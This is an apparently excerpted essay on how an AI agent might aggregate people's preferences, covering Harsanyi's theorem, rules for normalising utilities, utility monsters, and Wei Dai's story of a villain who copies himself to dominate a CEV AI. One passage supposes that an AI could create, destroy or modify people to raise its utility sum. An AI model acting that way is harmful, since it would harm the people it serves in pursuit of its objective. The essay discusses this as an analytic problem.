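Looking for programs might also help with the overlapping structures in Oesterheld's sum, since Ann's brain and the same brain without one neuron run nearly the same program. If we could remove any subset of a given 1,000 neurons without changing the goals we infer, her brain would contain $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, structures with her preferences.

This would be harmless if it multiplied everyone's preferences by the same number, but there is no reason to expect that. Imagine a world of 20 cells with two creatures, one occupying 5 cells and the other 10. There are $2^{15}$ regions that contain all of the small creature, but only $2^{10}$ that contain all of the large one. If adding inert surroundings doesn't change the inferred goals, the small creature counts 32 times as much. Spare surroundings would therefore give extra weight to small creatures,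 and spare neurons to large brains, regardless of what the creatures want.

Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, thinks this problem affects any theory that adds up the welfare of individuals, because minds don't have sharp edges and can contain one another. He uses a well-known thought experiment in which the people of China telephone each other in a pattern that reproduces how a brain works. If the whole then has a mind, it seems right to count both the citizens and the collective. But if one unimportant citizen hangs up, the remaining people still form much the same pattern, so it is unclear whether "China minus one person" was a second collective mind all along, with its own claim to be counted.

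Tomasik considers several ways to limit which systems count. Counting only the smallest minds would leave out a collective mind made up of citizens, while counting only the largest would leave out the citizens themselves. Counting only connected regions would exclude a system made of half his brain and half the brain of someone on the other side of the planet, but not his body plus a cubic centimetre of air. He finds it more promising to describe the process that makes up each kind of experience, and then count only the smallest systems that carry it out. This excludes the air but doesn't always pick out a single individual. If a process needs any 99 of 100 neurons, there are 100 different smallest systems, each lacking a different neuron.

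For now, Tomasik keeps what he calls the "hacky" approach of picking out the most obvious individuals at each level and weighting them by how sentient they seem. He would prefer a function that scores the universe without dividing it into individuals, but suspects this may be impossible because welfare seems to belong to particular systems. This difficulty applies directly to preference utilitarianism, since adding up utility functions requires identifying whose they are.

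### Whether trivial systems could outweigh people

Oesterheld worries that trivial agents could dominate the sum. For example, the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If each atom's preferences counted only $10^{-60}$ as much as a person's, together they would count as much as those of $10^{20}$ people, which is over ten billion times the number of people alive. Giving simple systems a tiny weight therefore protects people's interests only if the weight shrinks faster than the number of systems grows.

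The argument for giving simple systems some weight is that any cut-off looks arbitrary. Tomasik believes that every subsystem of the universe is conscious to some degree. A commenter on Filan's post compares bacteria with the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which form, grow, move towards lower pressure, split and disappear. He thinks we feel for the bacterium and not the bubble because we understand bubbles completely and can make more whenever we like. If he is right, a line between agents and mere mechanisms reflects our lack of understanding, which is a poor reason to disregard a system's preferences.

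Filan disagrees, because some optimisation algorithms still look like optimisers to him even though he understands them completely and could reproduce them. If agency is a fact about how a system works, bubbles may lack it, and then their number doesn't matter. A sum could also favour people without a cut-off. Each system affects a decision only to the extent that it fares better under some of the available options than others, and some systems will fare the same under all of them. Among the rest, opposite preferences may cancel out, as they did for the stones in the lamp example, but they need not for systems that all tend the same way, such as crystals or thermostats.

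Tomasik suggests concentrating on animals if they turn out to be vastly more sentient than everything else, and leaving the exact accounting to later generations. He isn't sure he would welcome their answer. He feels very strongly that ordinary animal suffering is terrible, and worries that a sufficiently abstract theory might lead people to overlook it.

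## Why utilities should be added, and what that assumes

Even if an AI agent learned everyone's utility function, it would still need a rule for combining them. It could add the utilities, multiply them, or look only at the lowest one. Bentham told his readers to add, but he never said why, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The best-known justification for adding is a theorem in Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

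### What Harsanyi proved

The theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of outcomes. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, takes the outcomes to be complete world histories, as this discussion also does. There are three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so some utility function $u_n$ represents them.
- The social ranking of lotteries meets the same four conditions, so some function $W$ represents it.
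- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking is indifferent too.

It follows that there are constants $c$ and $w_n$ such that

$$W(h) = c + \sum_n w_n\,u_n(h).$$

The constant $c$ doesn't affect the ranking, so this is the weighted sum from the first section.

These premises allow negative weights. As Hänni notes, minus the sum of everyone's utilities also satisfies the third premise, since it can't change when nobody's expected utility changes. Excluding this requires a stronger premise about unanimity, and Pivato sets out the versions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the social ranking puts one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If it also puts the first lottery strictly higher whenever at least one person strictly prefers it and nobody prefers the other, every weight is positive.

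Economists call conditions of this kind ex ante Pareto principles. "Ex ante" means that people compare the lotteries before they know how either will turn out.

### Why only a sum will do

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs very little algebra. Ann and Ben (Bob in the original) each receive a piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we can set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is $a$, and Ben's for a strawberry is $b$. Social utility $W$ is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts.

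The first step compares two ways of using a coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann: apple, Ben: strawberry | Ann: coconut, Ben: coconut |
| Separately | Ann: apple, Ben: coconut | Ann: coconut, Ben: strawberry |

Under both arrangements, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has any reason to prefer one arrangement, so the social ranking must be indifferent as well. Because $W$ values a toss at the average of its two results, and two coconuts are worth 0,

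$$W(\text{apple, strawberry}) = W(\text{apple, coconut}) + W(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

The second step finds the two terms on the right. A utility of $a$ for an apple means that Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. If Ben gets a coconut in any case, he is indifferent too. The value of "apple, coconut" is therefore $a$ times the value of "banana, coconut". Call that second value $w_A$, and let $w_B$ be the value of "coconut, banana". The same reasoning for Ben gives

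$$W(\text{apple, strawberry}) = w_A\,a + w_B\,b.$$

The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk consider this harmless because ethics can deal with merely possible situations. But preferences over world histories can make some combinations impossible even in principle. If Ann and Ben both care only that a certain forest survives, no history satisfies one of them and frustrates the other.

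Hänni's proof doesn't need the assumption. It represents each utility function as a list of numbers, one per history. If $W$ were not a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions plus a constant, we could shift a little probability between histories so that the expected value of $W$ changed but everyone's expected utility stayed the same. Everyone would be indifferent to the shift, but the social ranking would place the new probabilities above or below the old ones, which contradicts the third premise. Without the assumption, the weights may not be unique. For example, if Ann and Ben have the same utility function, weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 2 and 0.

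The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* argues that the premises look harmless one at a time but assume the conclusion when combined. It applies the same reasoning to holidays that differ only in distance and duration. Suppose we value a lottery between two trips at the average of their values, and also define the lottery's "distance" and "duration" as averages. With suitable scales, the value of a trip must then be its distance plus its duration. This is absurd, because we could have measured distance on a logarithmic scale instead, and value can't be a plain sum on both scales.

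The comparison with kilometres is imperfect because Ann has preferences between lotteries and her utility function already reflects them, so averaging her utilities is more than a convention. But the post is right that it is a strong requirement for the social value of a lottery to depend only on each person's expected utility. In the table above, this means it can't matter whether Ann and Ben win together or one wins while the other loses.

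### An AI that nobody agrees with

In the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, AlexMennen applies the theorem to AI. (CEV, or "coherent extrapolated volition", is a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully.) He assumes that every person and the AI maximise expected utility, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that there is at least one pair of options that everyone ranks the same way. He concludes that the AI must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, or it will sometimes choose an option that everyone likes less.

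To see why, suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI strictly prefers B. Suppose also that everyone prefers C to D. The AI must choose between two lotteries. The first almost certainly yields A, with a tiny chance of C. The second almost certainly yields B, with the same tiny chance of D. Everyone prefers the first lottery because it offers C instead of D. But if that chance is small enough, the AI's preference for B over A outweighs any preference it has for C over D, so it picks the second.

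In a simple case, lottery L gives two people utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and option S gives each of them 0.45 for certain. Each person has an expected utility of 0.5 from L, so both prefer L to S.

| How the agent scores a history | L | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.5 | 0.45 | L |
| Lowest utility (maximin) | 0 | 0.45 | S |
| Average of the square roots of utilities | 0.5 | 0.67 | S |

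The curve used earlier to illustrate Hibbard's compromise also favours S, by 0.57 to 0.5.

Maximin can give everyone a lower expected utility than summing does, even if each option has a certain outcome. In an example from the comments on AlexMennen's post, options A, B and C give two people utilities of (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0). The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C. A maximin agent chooses B in both cases, so each person's expected utility is 1. An agent that maximises the sum chooses A in the first case and C in the second, so each person's expected utility is 2.

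Another commenter asked why such failures should be decisive if they might be rare. AlexMennen replied that anyone who noticed one would want to add a rule that the AI must choose any option everyone prefers. But an AI with this rule no longer maximises expected utility. In the example above, a maximin agent with the extra rule prefers S to (1, 0) and S to (0, 1), yet prefers a toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) to S. This violates independence and makes the agent unreliable. Suppose the agent chooses the toss, Ann wins, and S is still available. Ben now wants S, so the two no longer agree, and the agent returns to maximin and switches to S. Both people get 0.45, although before the toss both wanted the agent to keep to its result. More generally, Hammond points out that agents who don't maximise expected utility risk abandoning their own plans even when nothing unforeseen has happened.

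Allowing slight violations of the Pareto principle doesn't help much either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the theorem's conclusion nearly holds when its assumptions nearly hold, so an agent that maximises expected utility and only slightly violates the principle must have a goal close to a weighted sum.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes a fixed collection of people with fixed preferences, but it doesn't determine who belongs in that collection. AlexMennen's post originally left this assumption unstated. A commenter pointed out the omission, and also that people can reject a theorem's conclusion by rejecting one of its premises. AlexMennen agreed and edited the post to state the assumption, suggesting the people alive now as one possible group. If the group can change, the AI may have reason to create, destroy or modify people to raise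 the sum.

It doesn't guarantee equal weights either. A commenter observed that an AI that adopted one person's utility function would pass AlexMennen's test, because that function is a weighted sum in which everyone else's weight is zero. The strongest Pareto condition rules out this dictatorship, but it still allows one person to count a million times as much as another.

The theorem also doesn't put people's utilities on a common scale. If the weights are positive, we can write $W$ as a plain sum by rescaling each utility function to include its weight. The plain sum is no fairer than the weighted one, because both rank outcomes the same way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights on a common scale by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. That principle makes sense only if we can already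 compare one person's well-being with another's. Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepted the premises would have to act as if they were making such comparisons, even without enough facts to make them objectively.

### Fairness before and after the toss

People who care about equality may still prefer S, even though Ann and Ben both prefer L. Ann and Ben know that L will leave one of them with nothing, and they agree to it only because they don't know which one. If they knew, that person would object. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, some philosophers therefore accept the Pareto principle for known outcomes and reject it for lotteries. In the fruit example, they would reject the first step of the proof, because Ann and Ben never envy each other if they win or lose together, but one always ends up worse off than the other if they win separately.

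AlexMennen replies that equality is good because people are averse to risk, and that their utility functions already take this into account. By definition, a utility of 0.45 is exactly as good for Ann as a 45 per cent chance of the best result and a 55 per cent chance of the worst. However cautious she is, L gives her a better chance than that, so choosing S overrides her own judgement about which risks to take. This seems a good answer to someone who values equality for the sake of the people concerned, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself.

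Other critics accept the Pareto principle but reject independence for the social ranking. The economist Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967. A commenter on AlexMennen's post gives the example of six people who all want one indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die to decide who gets it seems fairer than just handing it to someone. But if all six outcomes are equally good, an agent that maximises expected utility must value the die roll at their average, which is no better than any of them. If one person likes pie slightly more than the others do, an agent that maximises an equally weighted sum of utilities must give that person the slice without rolling the die.

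Fairness matters even more if people have to agree to build the AI. Suppose one agent gets a utility of 1 if at least 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, while another wants the same amount of staples. Without an AI, they will fight, and each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that is certain to make one of the two leaves the other agent worse off than fighting would. If the AI instead tosses a coin to choose between paperclips and staples, each agent's expected utility is 0.5, compared with 0.3 from fighting, so both gain. But no AI that maximises expected utility can strictly prefer the coin toss to both of its outcomes.

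One suggested solution is to toss the coin first and let the result determine the AI's utility function. Both agents would accept this in advance, and the AI would then maximise expected utility. The commenter who raised the problem wasn't satisfied, because the two agents have to work out the fair arrangement themselves, and the finished AI would maximise only paperclips or only staples. Another commenter questioned the requirement that nobody be made worse off, because it would forbid freeing a slave if the kidnapper enjoys keeping them.

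Hammond's approach suggests a different reply, which is that a full enough description of an outcome can include whatever matters about how it came about. A history includes the die roll as well as who got the pie. "Ann got the slice after a fair roll" and "Ann got the slice because the agent arbitrarily picked her" are therefore different histories, and ranking the first higher doesn't violate independence. This works well for preference utilitarianism if people want fair treatment, because their utility functions will then score the first history higher. If nobody cares how the agent chooses, fairness adds nothing to the sum.

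### Do the numbers measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark have argued that the theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism even if all its premises are true. A utilitarian wants to add up welfare, whereas the theorem adds up numbers that represent choices between lotteries. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the difference with a utility function equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have the same total well-being as one person with 10 and another with none, but the sum of utilities is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. A rule that maximises the sum of utilities therefore gives priority to the worse off.

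The difference can affect who gets what. Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 dollars to divide, and each has a utility of 0 with nothing and 1 with the whole amount. Ann dislikes gambling, and her utility is the square root of the fraction she receives. Ben is neutral about risk, and his utility equals the fraction he receives. With equal weights, giving Ann 25 dollars and Ben 75 yields the highest total utility, 1.25, while an equal split yields about 1.21. If each dollar does both of them the same amount of good, Ann gets less only because she dislikes gambling.

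One way to answer the objection is to assume that a lottery is better for someone exactly when it gives her more expected well-being. Utility and well-being then rise in proportion. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this assumption Bernoulli's Hypothesis and concede that it looks implausible at first, because it implies that a sure level of well-being is no better for a person than an even chance of doubling it or losing it all.

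Greaves answers that Sen and Weymark are asking for a definite measure of well-being that may never have existed, because Bentham and his followers hadn't settled which of several possible measures they meant. Similarly, saying that one box is twice the size of another is ambiguous until we specify volume or side length. On this view, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague idea exact, not confusing his numbers with the real amount of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, instead respond by starting with an independent utilitarian ranking, which adds up individual utilities when there is no risk. They then show that a social observer who satisfies the theorem's conditions must judge by a weighted version of that sum.

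The objection is weaker against preference utilitarians than against hedonists, since preference utilitarians don't claim to add up pleasure. But how strongly Ann wants something still seems different from how much risk she would take to get it, and her utility function measures only the risk she would take.

The theorem also doesn't support adding numbers that aren't derived from preferences over lotteries. Hibbard's agent averages people's ratings of their futures. For the theorem to apply, a person's rating of 0.5 would have to mean that she is indifferent between that future and an even chance of futures she rates at 0 and 1, and nothing in his design ensures this. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models on the preferences of varied users, also cites the theorem in favour of utilitarian aggregation but notes that its own utilities apply to definite outcomes, not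 lotteries.

### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. In 1995 Philippe Mongin showed that it fails if people have different beliefs as well as different utilities. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler gave the example of two people who agree to a duel because each expects to win. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −2 and not fighting is worth 0. If each thinks they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.7 from the duel, and under the Pareto principle the AI should let them fight. But exactly one of them will win, so their total utility will be −1 whatever the true odds are. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

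AlexMennen doesn't think this is a serious problem for AI, because the AI could estimate the odds better than anyone else and apply the Pareto principle to what people would prefer if they shared its estimates. This seems right for the duel, because a reason to defer to people about what they want isn't a reason to defer to them about who shoots better. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, separate objective from subjective uncertainty and offer two compromises between judging by people's expectations and judging by results.

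Correcting people's beliefs is less suitable if they have to agree to build the machine in the first place, since they will judge the plan by the beliefs they have. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what a machine must do so that no other policy would be better for one player, by that player's own lights, without being worse for another. It evaluates each player's utility with that player's own beliefs. It also changes the players' weights as observations come in, according to how well each player predicted them:

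$$w_n^{\text{new}} \propto w_n\,P_n(o),$$

where $P_n(o)$ is the probability that player $n$ gave to the observation $o$. For example, suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights, and Ann gives rain a probability of 0.8 while Ben gives it 0.2. If it rains, Ann's interests count four times as much as Ben's from then on. If it stays dry, his count four times as much as hers.

Both may accept these terms because each expects to gain from them. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) describes such an agreement as implicitly settling a bet, and warns that it works only if both sides still honour it afterwards. The agreement conflicts with the earlier conclusion that evidence should not change people's weights. That conclusion still seems right ethically, since being wrong about the weather doesn't make Ben's suffering matter less. Critch's rule describes a bargain that people with different beliefs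 could make, which may be a poor guide to what is best for them.

### Preferences that don't fit the premises

The theorem also assumes that each person maximises expected utility, and real people often don't. Suppose a decision affects only Ann, and she makes the two common choices in Allais's example, which no utility function fits. Everyone else is indifferent, so the strongest Pareto condition requires the social ranking to copy both of her choices. But the theorem also requires the social ranking to maximise expected utility, so its premises contradict each other.

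AlexMennen suggests treating people as if they had consistent underlying preferences that their decisions express imperfectly. One commenter objected that someone can rank outcomes coherently without handling probabilities as the theorem requires. Another expected that an AI would first work out what people would want if they were rational. The theorem's premises would then hold, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the AI can't tell from behaviour alone which of Ann's two choices was the mistake.

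Even consistent preferences may be a poor basis for the Pareto principle if they concern other people. Hänni thinks there are reasons to accept the principle only when each person's preferences reflect their own welfare. A self-denying mother might rather work herself to exhaustion than cause her family the slightest inconvenience, and her family might be happy to let her. Everyone would then prefer this arrangement, so it would be better according to the principle. A preference utilitarian who counts preferences about the whole history has to agree, unless they discount some of what the mother wants.

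Incomplete preferences are easier to accommodate. We can give Ann several utility functions, one for each way of settling what she is undecided about, and say that she prefers one lottery to another only if all of them agree. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended the theorem to people with incomplete preferences, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes rules that preserve some kinds of unanimity that theirs can miss. The social ranking can then also be incomplete, with several weighted sums instead of one. If one sum is higher for a history in which Ann becomes a musician and another is higher for a history in which she becomes a surgeon, the ranking doesn't determine which the agent should bring about.

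## How much each preference should count

Harsanyi's theorem leads to a weighted sum of people's utilities but doesn't specify the weights. Choosing them means comparing one person's gain with another's and deciding whether some preferences should have no weight.

### Whose stake is larger

A person's choices show how her preferences compare with each other, but not how they compare with anyone else's. In an essay reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Harsanyi considers a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. Winning must matter to him roughly a thousand times as much as losing $5. But rescaling his utility function would leave that ratio unchanged, so we can't infer from his purchase whether he wants the money more than his neighbour does.

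Harsanyi thinks taking large risks is still evidence of strong desire. His example is someone who risks his life to escape a despotic government and get a university education. The risk shows that this person values the education highly compared with his life, but someone who cared only moderately about education and little about staying alive would run the same risk.

People make such comparisons anyway. If a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, somebody has to judge who needs it most. Harsanyi says we do this by imagining ourselves in the other person's position, with that person's tastes, education and background. We then assume that, once we have allowed for those differences, the other person would react much as we would, which he calls the similarity postulate. Because the postulate requires allowing for differences in taste, someone who hates fish can't use it to conclude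 that a fish lover gets nothing from eating herring.

Nobody can test the postulate, because nobody has access to another person's feelings. Harsanyi replies that we rely on the same assumption when we believe that other people have feelings, since a world of mindless robots would look exactly like ours. He argues that it would be illogical to accept that others enjoy a good dinner but deny that they enjoy it about as much as we do. This is a good argument for comparing human beings, but it helps much less with the thermostats and crystals in Oesterheld's sum, whose position nobody can imagine being in.

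Extended preferences are a more formal version of the same idea. They rank being Ann in one history, with Ann's tastes, against being Ben in another, with Ben's tastes. If someone has consistent preferences over lotteries between such positions, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that a single utility function covers both lives for her. But people may disagree about these rankings. A scholar might rather be a frustrated scholar than a contented athlete, while the athlete might have the opposite preference.

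Hammond treats the disagreement as an ethical one. He takes interpersonal comparisons to be society's preferences between different kinds of people. A preference for healthy people over sick ones, for example, measures what society gains by healing the sick. If one kind of person has a welfare of 2 and another a welfare of 1, adding one person of the first kind is as good as adding two of the second. This gives the comparison an exact meaning, but the numbers represent a moral judgement, so we can't use them to justify it.

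Another reply is that there is no fact about how people's utilities compare, and we should adopt a fair convention. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the same rule could be used to describe how people's utilities really compare, to depart from the real comparison for the sake of fairness, or to provide a scale where no real comparison exists. The objection that Ann cares more is strong against a rule meant to describe the facts, but weaker against a convention.

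### Putting utilities on one scale

The simplest convention gives everyone's best history a utility of 1 and everyone's worst history a utility of 0:

$$\hat u_n(h) = \frac{u_n(h) - \min u_n}{\max u_n - \min u_n}.$$

The mathematician John Isbell proposed this range rule in 1959, and economists call the sum of the resulting utilities relative utilitarianism. The rule is easy to state, and it ensures that nobody can contribute more than 1 to the total. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that it was the only possible way to compare people if utility merely represents strength of preference. (Hibbard's ratings also run from 0 to 1, but nothing makes a person use the whole scale.)

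Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject Hausman's claim and prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how far a person's utilities spread around their average. The rule divides each utility function by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance:

$$\hat u_n(h) = \frac{u_n(h) - \bar u_n}{\sigma_n}, \qquad \sigma_n^2 = \sum_h p(h)\,\big(u_n(h) - \bar u_n\big)^2.$$

Here $\bar u_n$ is the person's average utility, and $p(h)$ is the weight each history gets in the average and the variance. Most of their article is about a decision maker who is unsure which moral theory is right and needs to put the theories on one scale, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people.

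Cotton-Barratt and colleagues aim to give everyone "equal say", and they make this exact in two ways, the first of which is geometric. With four histories, a utility function is a list of four numbers, or a point in four-dimensional space. The functions that give every history the same number form a straight line. A person whose function lies on that line is indifferent between all the histories and has no influence on how the sum ranks them. Her influence grows with her distance from the line, so we should rescale everyone's function until all the distances are equal. If we measure distance in the ordinary way, this equalises the variance. If we measure it by the largest difference on any single history, it equalises the range. They find ordinary distance more natural, but admit that it isn't obviously correct.

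Their other argument comes from voting theory. If we know nothing about what other people want and give one person a tiny amount of extra weight, equalising the variance makes the expected benefit the same whoever that person is. Equalising only the chance of changing the decision would give a different rule, based on the average difference between pairs of options. They prefer to count the benefit because it matters more to get one's way about a million deaths than about a pinprick.

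They also test the rules on particular cases. To show that the range rule was arbitrary, Sen once suggested another way to assign values between 0 and 1, in which a person's worst option gets 0 and the values of all her options add up to 1. But his rule gives mirror-image preferences different weights. Suppose Ann finds one of four histories terrible and the other three equally good, while Ben finds one wonderful and the other three equally bad. Under Sen's rule, the gap between good and bad is 1/3 for Ann and 1 for Ben, so his preferences count three times as much as hers. The range and variance rules give their preferences equal weight.

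The range rule does badly when some people divide options into only two classes. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism that ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the remaining 1 per cent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. Under the range rule, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she must not lie. Similarly, a person who cares about only one yes-or-no question has their whole range at stake in it, while a person with many interests has to spread their range across all of them.

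### A case where the rules disagree

Let Ann and Ben have the following utilities for four histories.

| History | Ann | Ben | Range rule | Unit variance | Unit variance without c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.38 | 2.22 |
| b | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.24 | 2.34 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 | – |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ann and Ben both use the full range from 0 to 1, so the range rule just adds their utilities, and b wins. If every history has the same weight, Ann's standard deviation is about 0.42 and Ben's is 0.5. The variance rule therefore multiplies her utilities by 2.38 and his by 2, and a wins. The table leaves out the averages because subtracting them would lower every total by the same amount. Ben is like the theory that divides options into two classes, and the variance rule counts his preferences for less than Ann's.

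Removing c, which neither rule chose, lowers Ann's multiplier to 2.22 and raises Ben's to 2.12. The variance rule therefore switches from a to b, even though a and b are the same as before and neither person has changed their mind about them.

Describing the options differently can have the same effect. Suppose c is still available, but we split a into two histories that differ only in the position of a pebble, which neither person cares about. Ann's favourite outcome now appears twice, which spreads out her utilities and lowers her multiplier to 2.11. Ben's multiplier is 2.04, and b wins by 2.25 to 2.11. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists indifference to such cloning as one condition we might want a rule to meet.

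Adding an irrelevant option can also change the range rule's result. Suppose we add a history e, worth −1 to Ben and 0 to Ann. Nobody would choose it, but it doubles Ben's range. On the new scale, a is worth 0.5 to him and b is still worth 1, so a now beats b by 1.5 to 1.1.

We could instead take the scale from a theory of bargaining. John Nash's solution maximises the product of people's gains over what each would get without an agreement. It needs no interpersonal comparison, because doubling Ben's utilities doubles every product and leaves the best option unchanged. If Ann and Ben get d without an agreement and can agree on lotteries, Nash's solution gives a 4/9 chance of a and a 5/9 chance of b. Ann's expected utility is then 0.5 and Ben's is about 0.56. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each person the same share of the most they could hope to gain, and here that share is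 about 0.53.

The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes both solutions as collective normalisations, meaning that each person's scale may depend on everyone else's utilities. Nash's solution implies a multiplier of 1 divided by the person's gain, which is 2 for Ann and 1.8 for Ben. With these multipliers, a and b both total 2, so the sum gives no reason to prefer the lottery to choosing a, which was Diamond's complaint about fairness.

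Bargaining is a sensible model if people have to agree before anyone builds the agent, but it also rewards power. If Ann could secure 0.5 for herself by force and leave Ben with nothing, Nash's solution would raise the chance of *a* from 44 to 72 per cent.

According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, these defects are unavoidable. Unless one party dictates the result, no such normalisation is both efficient and independent of irrelevant alternatives, and none is immune to lying. In the table, for example, Ann could claim that b is worth nothing to her. Under the range rule, b's total would then fall from 1.1 to 1, so b would tie with her preferred option instead of beating it.

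### One scale for all decisions

The reversals happened because we recalculated the scale whenever the list of options changed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any statistical rule applied separately to each decision can produce cyclic preferences. In a choice between two options, such a rule depends only on which one each person prefers, so it is equivalent to majority voting. Suppose that, of ten people, four rank C above B above A, three rank A above C above B, and three rank B above A above C. B then beats A by 7 to 3, C beats B by 7 to 3, and A beats C by 6 to 4.

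A separate scale for each decision also treats every decision as equally important to everyone. If the only options are to paint the bench outside Ann's house or cut off Ben's electricity, his loss and her gain both count as 1.

They therefore recommend setting the scale once, over all the decisions that might arise, and weighting each option by a prior probability distribution that doesn't change as the agent learns. Removing c then makes no difference, and neither does counting a as two histories, provided that the two share the weight a had before. This seems the right approach for a function that ranks whole histories, but it requires much more information. To scale Ann's preference between two holidays, we have to know where both fall in the distribution of everything that could ever happen.

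Setting the scale this way also lets far-fetched possibilities affect ordinary decisions. Suppose Ben cares only about ice cream, which is worth 1 to him. Ice cream is worth 1 to Ann too, but an odd number of stars in the galaxy is worth 99 to her. Nobody can change the number of stars, so Ann and Ben always make the same choices. Under the range rule, her ice cream counts for 0.01 and his counts for 1. If she stopped caring about the stars, her ordinary wishes would count a hundred times as much.

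The variance rule solves this problem only if the strange wish concerns something improbable. Suppose Ann and Ben each have an even chance of getting ice cream. If Ann's other wish, worth 99, is for an event with a one-in-a-million chance, her standard deviation rises from 0.5 to about 0.51, and her wish for ice cream loses only 2 per cent of its weight. But if her other wish is for the number of stars to be odd, which has a chance of one half, her standard deviation rises to about 49.5, and the variance rule reduces the weight of her wish for ice cream almost as much as the range rule does.

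We could leave such wishes out by calibrating everyone on a set of familiar goods and harms, such as a good meal or a broken leg. But somebody would have to choose the set, and the choice would favour people who care a lot about things outside it. The range rule also has trouble with utility functions that have no maximum. If someone would always exchange one kitten for a one-in-$N$ chance of $N$ kittens, however large $N$ is, we can't set her best history to 1 unless something limits the number of kittens.

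### Utility monsters and copies

Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Under the range rule, the utilities of the monster's best and worst histories differ by 1, like anyone else's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that we might want to limit its influence for fairness even if its preferences really are much stronger than ours.

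The same limit raises the influence of very simple beings. If a thermostat has any preference at all, its whole range is devoted to the temperature of one room, while a person has to divide hers between her health, her children and everything else. A rule that puts every system on the same scale would therefore turn Tomasik's thermostats into utility monsters. To avoid this, we would need a separate weight for how much each kind of system matters, which no normalisation provides.

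A limit on how much each individual counts doesn't stop someone from gaining influence by making copies of themselves. In Wei Dai's short story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, Dr. Evil has lost the race to build the first powerful AI, and his rivals are about to launch a system that will act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition and count everyone equally. He scans his own brain and makes a trillion copies, which fit into his limited storage because near-identical files compress well. He gives each copy a unique experience in case identical copies count only once. The rest of humanity then has less than 1 per cent of the weight.

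A commenter on Dai's story considers counting only people alive at some earlier date, such as 2000. But this would favour groups that had grown quickly over the previous century, and any other date would have the same problem. Another commenter proposes ignoring changes in numbers that people make on purpose. A third points out that nobody wants to add votes for the descendants Carthage would have had if Rome hadn't destroyed it. A rule based on intentions would also miss innocent cases, such as a scientist who has split himself into trillions of copies to test different hypotheses and hasn't yet merged them when the counting starts.

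Others suggest including all the people who could possibly exist. Dai answers that this requires a definition of "human" that separates human minds from all other possible minds. If we define a human mind by its closeness to a typical one, whoever chooses the typical mind also chooses the result. If we take the average of existing people as typical, Dr. Evil can skew the average by making his copies before we calculate it.

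Perhaps the best defence is to give Dr. Evil a single weight and divide it among his copies. This protects everyone else, but if the copies are conscious, each one's wish to avoid pain would count for only a trillionth as much as an ordinary person's. It would also be hard to say how similar two minds must be to share a weight, since people who were never copied can resemble each other too.

### Malicious preferences

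Suppose 10,000 people would each gain 0.001 from watching Ben being tortured, and Ben would lose 1. The total is then higher by 9 if he is tortured. The problem is that the sum counts the spectators' pleasure in his pain at all, so giving everyone equal weight doesn't solve it.

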